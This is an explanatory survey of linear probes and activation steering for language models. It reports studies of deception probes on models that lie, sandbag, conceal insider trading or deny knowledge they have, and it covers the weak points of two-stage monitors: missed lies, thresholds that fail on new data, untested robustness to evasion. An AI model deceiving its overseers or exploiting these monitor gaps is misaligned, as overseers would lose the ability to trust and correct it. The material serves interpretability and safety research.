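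These negatives mattered because the direction for hacking (relative to the rest of the same transcript) had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the direction for declining. Meek and colleagues think both directions partly reflect an approaching decision, since both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts. A probe trained on hacking against everything else could therefore have flagged any passage where the model was about to decide. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part.

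Realistic data are harder to label. The language model that labelled the passages agreed with human annotations at an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes when scored against such labels, so a low score may partly reflect labelling errors. Scores from small test sets are also imprecise. An AUROC of 0.8 on 22 examples, half of them positive, has a standard error of about 0.10.

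### Deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B

The best-known result on unfamiliar data comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a probe on single-sentence facts and tested it on Llama-3.3-70B's own replies in situations such as sandbagging and concealing insider trading. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, they reported that it caught at least 96% of the deceptive replies.

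Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. With the correction, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures. This recall is still impressive on situations so unlike the training data, but the probe misses about one deceptive reply in four.

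Cooney and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on many newer models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest replies correctly passed. The median was 0.85 on questions where a prompt had told the model to lie or be honest, but fell to 0.52 on models the researchers had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. One of these models assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of about 5%.

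AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent. Much of the loss in performance came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

To test whether the probes failed because the model had been trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt instead. The probes still did badly, so the more likely cause is that this kind of lie differs from those in the probes' training data. A different probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but scored only 0.65 across the models trained to lie. Training the models to lie is therefore a plausible cause of this probe's lower accuracy.

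A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, at 0.82. That comparison favours it, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They had good reason to filter the cases, since a probe that finds no lie in a model trained to lie might be right. When they examined seven families of such models from earlier research, they found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they were saying.

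*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of a threshold failing on new data. In one dataset, Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though it has been shown to know them. A probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. This can happen when all the replies in the new dataset score low. If the threshold is 5, the lies score 3 and the honest answers score 1, the AUROC is a perfect 1 but the recall is zero.

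Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge and most of the honest answers aren't, so a rule that checks whether the reply denies knowing the answer gets 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% got 0.926 or more.

A fairer comparison uses only replies that say exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were false and 112 were true. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.779, while 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or higher. The probe therefore seems to detect something beyond the wording, though the true and false denials answer different questions, so the topic could account for some of the difference. More studies could use random directions as a baseline, since they take little compute.

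### Persona coordinates

If probes fail because they learn the quirks of a dataset, one remedy is to limit what they can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same ten questions in 16 roles. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, seven were honest, such as a whistleblower, and one was the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the three directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ along which these averages varied most. A text with average activation $z$ then has three coordinates:

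$$(u_1 \cdot z,\ u_2 \cdot z,\ u_3 \cdot z)$$

A logistic probe learns from these three numbers instead of the thousands in the full activation. It can still learn a quirk, but only one that shows up along these directions. The directions come from the roles, so choosing them requires no test data.

Mahadik and Skapars did the same for sycophancy, with roles such as flatterer and blunt adviser. They trained probes on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested them on the others. Persona coordinates improved most results on unfamiliar datasets but worsened some on familiar ones. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Ordinary probes trained on a dataset in one group worked well on the rest of that group but poorly on the other group, where the coordinates helped most. Combining coordinates from deceptive and sycophantic roles also helped probes trained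 on one behaviour detect the other.

These results come from two small models, and one of the test sets had only 22 examples. Al Zami and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.3-70B, using five deception datasets and a set of instruction pairs. Ordinary probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on. On the others, the averages were:

| Detector | Mean AUROC on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|
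| Probe on three persona coordinates | 0.639 |
| Ordinary probe trained on one dataset | 0.732 |
| Deceptive roles minus honest roles, original set | 0.832 |
| Ordinary probe trained on all the other datasets together | 0.850 |
| Deceptive roles minus honest roles, with ten more roles | 0.916 |

The three coordinates worsened results in the larger model. A mean-difference direction between the deceptive and honest roles did much better, even though it requires no labelled lies.

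The 0.916 calls for some caution because Al Zami and colleagues added the ten roles, several of which deny knowledge they have, after the original direction failed on the dataset of denials. Without that dataset, the wider set of roles and the probe trained on all the other datasets scored almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. A direction made from sycophantic roles, none of them deceptive, scored higher than both, at 0.936. This is evidence against the idea that these directions isolate deception.

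The persona direction also beat an ordinary single-dataset probe in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B (by 0.094) and Gemma-3-27B (by 0.175), but it was worse by 0.106 in Qwen2.5-72B. In an outside competition, on eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues had not used before, it scored 0.705 and an ordinary probe scored 0.784. Persona directions are worth trying when there are no labelled examples. When there are, training on many different datasets looks safer, but it does not always help. Hopkins and colleagues found that training their fine-tuned detectors on more kinds of lie did not make them better at detecting new kinds.

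### High-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues got better results with high-stakes requests. They trained their probes on synthetic requests and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, mental health discussions and requests to use software tools. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, and they performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned for the task.

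This worked much better than detecting deception, partly because the stakes of a request are usually visible in the text, so the probe doesn't have to detect anything about the model's intentions. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's labelling errors, and the test can't reveal them. Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels, however.

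At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where a false alarm would affect users.

### When the behaviour is rare

Most test sets are about half positive, but the behaviour is far rarer in real conversations. Suppose a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate monitors 100,000 conversations, of which 100 show the behaviour. It correctly flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct.

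In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations show the behaviour, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a precision of 99%. With the 43% recall of McKenzie and colleagues' probe, precision in the example falls to 4%.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Few test sets are large enough to measure a rate that low. If a probe raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless examples, its true false-positive rate is probably below $3/n$, so showing that the rate is under 0.09% takes at least 3,300 harmless examples with no false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' smallest test set has 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes, so one false alarm gives a rate of 2.3%.

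The harmless examples should also come from the traffic the probe will monitor. The threshold needs rechecking whenever that traffic changes and after a model update, because an update can make the probe less accurate.

### Letting a language model check the uncertain cases

The usual way to deal with the false alarms is to add a second stage. The probe scores every conversation against two thresholds. Conversations below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model classifies the ones in between.

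In the example, suppose the lower threshold lets 95% of harmless conversations through. If the language model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on the conversations it reads, the outcome might be:

| Probe score | With the behaviour | Without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 3 | 94,905 | all pass |
| Between them | 57 | 4,985 | language model flags 51 and 50 |
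| Above both | 40 | 10 | all raise an alarm |

The system catches 91 of the 100 cases, about as many as the probe did alone, with 60 false alarms instead of 999, so about 60% of its alarms are correct. The language model reads only 5% of the conversations. If it read all of them without a probe, its 1% false-positive rate would again produce 999 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that conversations which confuse the probe are no harder than others for the language model, but they probably are harder. If the language model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless conversations it read, there would be 509 false alarms in total and precision would drop to 15%. How much a second stage helps depends mostly on whether the two monitors make different mistakes.

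McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the probe with a language model could beat either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. For stronger language models, the combination typically matched the model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. One fine-tuned 8B model did no better when it read every request than when it read only the 40% the probe was least certain about. Adding the probe improved the peak performance of every monitor except the one that used the most compute, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

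The paper's rule for choosing uncertain cases would need to change in real use. It sends the language model the requests whose scores are closest to the median. That makes sense on a test set where half the requests are high-stakes, because the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one request in 1,000 were high-stakes, the rule would send the language model ordinary, harmless requests that don't need checking.

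### Accuracy and running cost for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models instructed to spot cyberattack requests. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The last column combines the errors on all the test sets, weighting false alarms in ordinary traffic heavily.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
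|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Probe with attention in rolling windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe with mean pooling | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The best choice depends on the kind of prompt. The windowed probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the language models, and it flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. If the probe were used alone and one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, its 0.7% false-positive rate would mean that only about 12% of its alarms were correct.

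The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Combining it with Flash gave the best results. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain, the weighted error was lower than for either alone. A combined system could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of Flash's running cost. But the error bars are wide, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data, so the results look slightly better than they would in use. Google has since put probes based on this work into the Gemini products that people use.

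Results on ordinary data do not show how well a probe would withstand someone deliberately trying to defeat it.

A linear probe takes little compute because it multiplies and adds only once for each entry of an activation. It needs about $2d$ operations per token, where $d$ is the activation's width. For Llama-3.3-70B, that is 16,384 operations. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations to process the same token, roughly a million times as many. This matches the reduction in compute that McKenzie and colleagues report.

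For 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, the probe's calculations would take about 2 milliseconds on an H100 running at 400 teraflops. The 8B monitor would take 33 minutes, or less than 2 minutes if it processed only the 5% of conversations that the probe passed to it. In practice, moving the activations would take longer than the probe's arithmetic.

The probe saves this compute only because the model already produces the activations as it answers. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually can't access them. It could run the text through an open model and probe that instead, but the forward pass would take about as much compute as having a model of the same size read the text as a monitor.

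## Steering the model along a direction

To steer a model, researchers choose a steering vector, the layers and tokens where they will add it, and a strength. They then attach a hook to each chosen layer, as they do when copying activations, but this hook adds the scaled vector to the layer's output at the chosen tokens. The model's parameters don't change, so removing the hooks restores its original behaviour.

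### Contrastive activation addition

Much current work builds on contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues applied to Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). The method starts with multiple-choice questions where one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. The researchers run each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter attached, and store the activation at the letter. With $n$ questions, the steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference

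$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

where $a_i^+$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour. When the model answers a new prompt, the hook replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

A vector made from a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. If the noise in each pair is independent, averaging 400 pairs cuts the noise to a twentieth. To choose a layer, they steered at each layer in turn with strengths of 1 and −1 and kept the one with the largest effect on multiple-choice answers.

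Vectors made from single answer letters also changed the models' free-form replies. Steering added to the effects of fine-tuning and system prompts with little loss of general ability, but steering at large strengths made the text worse.

### Layers and tokens

Bajwa and Poesio steered a block of five neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate direction for each layer. To choose the block, they steered each layer alone and picked the five neighbouring layers whose effects had the largest total. These were layers 11 to 15 for deception, and 6 to 10 for both high stakes and sycophancy. Their probes for high stakes and sycophancy worked best at layers 20 and 19, so the best layer for a probe can be too late for steering. One plausible reason is that the layers after the steered ones have to turn the change into different words.

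Steering at several layers makes the total push larger than the strength stated for each layer. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so if five layers were steered along identical directions with a strength of 1 at each, the total would be 5 after the fifth.

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer:

- Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt.
- Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the prompt.
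- Sadeghi and Becker started at the prompt's last token.
- *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) and Bajwa and Poesio steered the prompt and the reply.

Steering activations on the prompt's tokens can change how the model interprets the request as well as how it answers, while steering only the reply leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. In either case, the effect can continue after steering stops, because later tokens attend to the steered ones.

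### How much of the direction to add

The common steering operations all have the form

$$h' = h + g(h)\,d$$

where $d$ has length 1 and $g(h)$ is the amount to add. They differ only in how that amount depends on the activation. The table applies five of them to two activations, with the aim of weakening a behaviour. With $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the activation $(2, -1, 3)$ scores 3.6 and $(1, 2, -2)$ scores −1.

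| Operation | Amount $g(h)$ | Setting | New score, from 3.6 | New score, from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $\alpha$ | $\alpha = -2$ | 1.6 | −3 |
| Addition scaled to length | $a\lVert h\rVert$ | $a = -0.5$ | 1.7 | −2.5 |
| Ablation | $-d \cdot h$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| Setting the score to $c$ | $c - d \cdot h$ | $c = -1$ | −1 | −1 |
| Addition when a probe fires | $\alpha$ if $\theta \cdot h + b > t$, otherwise 0 | $\alpha = -2$, and the probe fires only on the higher score | 1.6 | −1 |

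*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present. In the table, addition leaves one activation at 1.6 and pushes the other, which needed no change, down to −3. Ablation sets both scores to zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. If texts without the behaviour average −1, ablation moves their activations slightly towards the behaviour. Setting the score to −1 instead avoids this.

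Scaling the steering vector to the activation's length makes it easier to compare models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, activations vary hundreds of times as widely in Gemma-3-12B as in Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector long enough to overwhelm Llama might have almost no effect on Gemma.

Steering only when a probe fires is meant to leave harmless inputs unaffected. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering three models towards answering "I don't know" on factual questions. When they steered every question, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, but only by 2 to 5 points on errors it repeated consistently. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model could give the right answer on another attempt.

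They then steered the model only on questions that a probe flagged as ones it probably couldn't answer. This protected correct answers, but only Qwen passed the test they had set in advance, which was to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on inconsistent errors while keeping at most half of the unwanted abstentions on correct answers. The method is also limited by the probe's accuracy, because if the probe misses 30% of the questions the model can't answer, the model gets no steering on them.

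Changing the strength of a steering vector can change which task it steers the model towards, not just how strongly it steers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

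These vectors were optimised to produce this result, so they don't show how often a mean difference behaves this way. Hewitt replies that mean differences are no more natural than trained vectors. Either way, testing a vector at one strength can't establish what it does at another.

### One unit per class gap

A strength of 2 means little when vectors have different lengths. Bajwa and Poesio therefore rescale every vector so that a strength of 1 covers the gap between the average activation without the behaviour and the average with it. For a mean difference this needs no rescaling, because adding $\Delta\mu$ to $\mu_0$ gives $\mu_1$. A vector in any other direction $\theta$ can only match the gap in the score, and the rescaled vector is

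$$v = \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\Delta\mu$ is (2, 1) and the Fisher direction is (0.5, 4). Their dot product is 5 and the squared length of the Fisher direction is 16.25, so the rescaled vector is (0.15, 1.23). Its length is 1.24, while the mean difference has a length of 2.24. At a strength of 1, each vector shifts the score along its own direction by the full gap between the means, but the mean difference moves the activation almost twice as far. If the mean difference changes the model's behaviour more, its greater length may be part of the reason.

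### Three ways to measure the effect

The **normalised indirect effect** (NIE) measures how much steering changes the model's judgement of a text. Bajwa and Poesio took it from Marks and Tegmark's work on truthfulness. They show the model two worked examples, then a transcript, then a question such as whether the assistant in the transcript was deceptive. The model doesn't generate any text. The researchers read off the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", which they call $PD$, and compute

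$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD^-$ is the average for transcripts without the behaviour, $PD^+$ is the average for transcripts with it, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for the transcripts without the behaviour when they are steered. If these are −0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, the NIE is 0.5, so steering had half the effect of switching to transcripts that show the behaviour. Steering applies only to the transcript's tokens, since steering the question could change the answer directly.

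The NIE can exceed 1, and it reached 1.53 when Bajwa and Poesio steered towards deception along a mean-difference direction at a strength of 2. It is also unreliable when the unsteered model barely distinguishes the two kinds of transcript. If $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ differ by only 0.05, a shift of that size counts as a complete effect.

The formula measures how well steering induces a behaviour. To measure suppression, researchers have to steer transcripts that already show the behaviour and reverse the calculation. Applying negative steering strengths to transcripts without the behaviour is a poor test of suppression because there is nothing to suppress.

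**Judged generation** measures what the model writes. Bajwa and Poesio removed the assistant's last reply from a conversation, generated a new one with the steered model, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to score it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and separately for coherence. The coherence score matters because a strongly steered model may produce nonsense that a judge still counts as sycophantic.

Each average score is based on 24 replies for one combination of direction and strength. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.7, so a one-point change could easily be noise. The judge's scores were also not checked against human ratings.

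**KL divergence on neutral text** measures the side effect. Sadeghi and Becker run ordinary Wikipedia sentences through the model with and without steering, and compare the probabilities of the next token:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_{w} p_0(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(w \mid x)}{p_T(w \mid x)}$$

$N$ is the set of sentences, $w$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities without and with steering. A divergence of 0 means that steering did not change the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible after a sentence and steering changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09$.

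This measure can also make strengths comparable. Sadeghi and Becker adjust the strength of every direction until they all have the same small $K$, then compare their effects on the behaviour. Suppose direction A changes the rate of sycophancy by 10 points with a $K$ of 0.04, and direction B changes it by 15 points with a $K$ of 0.16. For small pushes, $K$ grows with roughly the square of the strength. Halving B's strength would therefore reduce its $K$ to about 0.04 and its effect to about 7.5 points, so A is the better direction.

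Comparing directions at the same $K$ is usually fairer than comparing them at the same number of class gaps, because a direction can't appear more effective merely by disturbing the model more. But matching $K$ equalizes the disturbance only on neutral text, so two vectors with the same effect on Wikipedia sentences could damage the model's answers in conversation by very different amounts.

### Persona vectors

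In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, a method that automates much of the work of finding a direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Chen and colleagues studied traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) computes a steering vector from the model's answers to questions under five pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. For each prompt, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of each reply and then over replies. They subtract one average from the other in each pair, then average the five differences. They use activations from the layer where steering has the strongest effect, which is layer 20 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike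 CAA, this method uses the model's own free-form replies, so the vector comes from text closer to what it will steer.

Subtracting a persona vector from a model's activations while it runs suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along the vector can reveal changes in the model's character. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the vector could undo unwanted changes from fine-tuning, but strong steering also reduced the model's general ability, so they used the vectors during training instead.

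### Steering during training

To keep a model from acquiring a trait such as evil, researchers add the trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Adding the vector reduces how much of the trait the model has to learn from the data.

Suppose a model scores 0 along a sycophancy direction, and fitting some sycophantic training data requires a score of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until they raise the score to 3. If steering adds 3 during training, the parameters don't need to raise the score, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering adds only 1, the parameters learn to add the other 2. If it adds 5, they may learn to subtract 2, which leaves the model less sycophantic than before training once the steering stops. Real training is messier, because a model can fit the data in ways that don't involve this direction.

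*Inoculation Adapters* adds the vector to every token at a single layer, with strengths of 1 and 5. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) studies this method alongside inoculation prompting, which uses words for the same purpose. In inoculation prompting, each training example includes an instruction to show the trait, and researchers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Either method could have side effects on safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes a way to check for them when steering is applied during training. It fine-tunes models with sycophancy and hallucination vectors at strengths from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25. At each strength, it measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, as well as its general knowledge, its coherence and the trait itself. The run at strength 0 is an essential baseline because fine-tuning alone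 can weaken a model's refusals.

They also subtract the same vectors from the original model while it runs, but in that test they measure only the trait and coherence, so the results can't show which of the two methods is safer.

### Steering written into the weights

Some steering operations can be made permanent by changing the model's parameters. Adding the same vector $\alpha d$ after a layer has the same effect as adding it to a constant term in that layer's output. Ablation can be made permanent by replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - dd^\top W$, whose output has no component along $d$.

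*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) generalises this connection by deriving the conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, for small changes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Edit* that adding a fixed vector to the whole activation does unnecessary damage when only a few components produce the behaviour. They instead use the steering vector to decide how to edit individual components of the model.

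Researchers can also find a direction in the model's weights. The Alignment Forum post *steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to the model's weights changed traits such as sycophancy, and often generalised further than activation steering. But the method requires two training runs, and researchers can't apply the change to only a single token.

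A widely discussed weight edit from November 2026 turned out to be a form of steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, better at mathematics. Astra wasn't allowed to train the model. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

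Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. The difference between their average activations gave a direction $u$ for looping. Astra then edited the final matrix in the feed-forward step of layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of this matrix is a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream, and the edit changes it to

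$$w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ablation, and the column no longer adds anything along $u$. With $\alpha = 6$, a column that used to add 0.2 along $u$ adds −1.0 instead, so it now pushes against looping. Astra tried several versions on training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
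| Random direction | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that add most to looping, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The result for the random direction is good evidence that the improvement depends on the direction used, rather than on disturbing the model in general.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that this edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. For each token, it adds

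$$(v \cdot m)\,u$$

to the residual stream, where $m$ holds the activations inside the feed-forward step and $v$ has one number for each edited column. The direction is always $u$, but the strength depends on how active those columns are. Text that hardly activates them gets hardly any steering, much as if a probe had decided when to steer.

Wang and colleagues improved on the edit by training the part that sets its strength. Barry instead used linear programming to find the smallest $v$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and barely affects productive ones. This took a few minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra's search, and changed an eighth as many weights. Barry's edit reached 51.7% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

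Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real reasoning did. In Barry's tests the advantage was smaller (51.7% against 47.8%).

The edit removed an obstacle and probably taught the model no mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44% to 52% with long-form reasoning off, its default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

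### Single neurons as steering vectors

Each column in Astra's edit belongs to a single neuron. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A model such as Qwen3-8B therefore contains 442,368 possible steering vectors, and using one requires no labelled examples or training.

The difficulty is finding the right neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program), either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and what their vectors contribute to the model's output. The chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

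It can be hard to tell what a neuron's vector does from the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both findings help explain why single neurons can work as steering vectors.

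Some behaviours may need more than one neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

The *Neuron Persona Library* website records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when it was steered very strongly with each neuron's vector, in both directions. In about 4% of 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI; steered with one neuron's vector, for example, it said it was a smallpox virus.

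They began with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, and reduced it to as little as half that length if the reply was incoherent. Pushes this large may disturb the model whatever their direction, and about a third of strongly steered replies changed just because the software grouped the prompts differently. The replies are therefore weak evidence of what each neuron does in ordinary use, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when the creators repeated the test in three different groupings.

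## Choosing the direction to steer with

A fitted probe's direction can also be used for steering, but the direction that detects a behaviour best is usually not the one that changes it most. In most comparisons, the mean difference or a direction close to it steers better than the fitted probe's direction, even when it is clearly worse at detecting the behaviour.

### Why a good probe can be a poor push

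In the two-dimensional example, moving one class gap along the Fisher direction shifts the activation by (0.15, 1.23), although the classes differ by (2, 1), because the probe gives little weight to the noisy first entry. The shift covers 8% of the difference between the classes in the first entry and 123% in the second. The steered activation gets the same score as an average text with the behaviour, but it isn't close to the activations of such texts.

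If the later layers produce the behaviour mainly from the first entry, this push will do almost nothing. Noise in an entry makes it harder for a probe to tell texts apart, but it doesn't affect steering, because a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the entry's value.

If the later layers instead used only the second entry, the Fisher vector would have a slightly larger effect than the mean difference, even though it is little more than half as long. Finding out which entries a model uses requires an experiment.

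There is still a general reason to favour the mean difference. Multiplying a probe's direction by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the direction in which activations change, on average, as the score rises. For the Fisher direction, Sadeghi and Becker show that this is the mean difference:

$$\Sigma_h\theta = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu$$

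Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, and $\pi$ is the share of texts with the behaviour. When the classes are the same size, the bracket in the example is $1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2.25$. A text that scores 5 points higher on the Fisher probe has an activation higher by (2, 1) on average. Steering raises the score by the same 5 points, but with a change that is rare in ordinary texts.

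Correlated entries can make this worse. In the earlier example with deception and length, steering along the Fisher direction lowers the length entry, even though deceptive and honest texts are equally long.

The first evidence that the mean difference steers better than probe weights came from work on truthfulness. In their 2023 work on inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues compared three directions for steering attention heads: the weights of a logistic probe, the mean difference, and the direction found by Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels. The mean difference was clearly the most effective. Marks and Tegmark then compared the same three kinds of direction on data unlike the training data, and the mean difference changed the model's true-or-false judgements most. As a probe, it was worse than logistic regression on Llama-2-7B and about as good on the 13B and 70B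 models.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

These early studies compared only a few fixed directions, so they couldn't show whether an intermediate direction would steer better. Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range from the Fisher direction to the mean difference, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction had the same small side effect on Wikipedia sentences.

The truthfulness test used 409 questions and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. The sentiment test gave the model the first 24 words of a review, followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

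The table shows each direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The setting $\lambda$ is in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry. The best probes had $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$, and larger values give directions closer to the mean difference.

| Concept | Model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $10\tau$ | $100\tau$ | $\tau$, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
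| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
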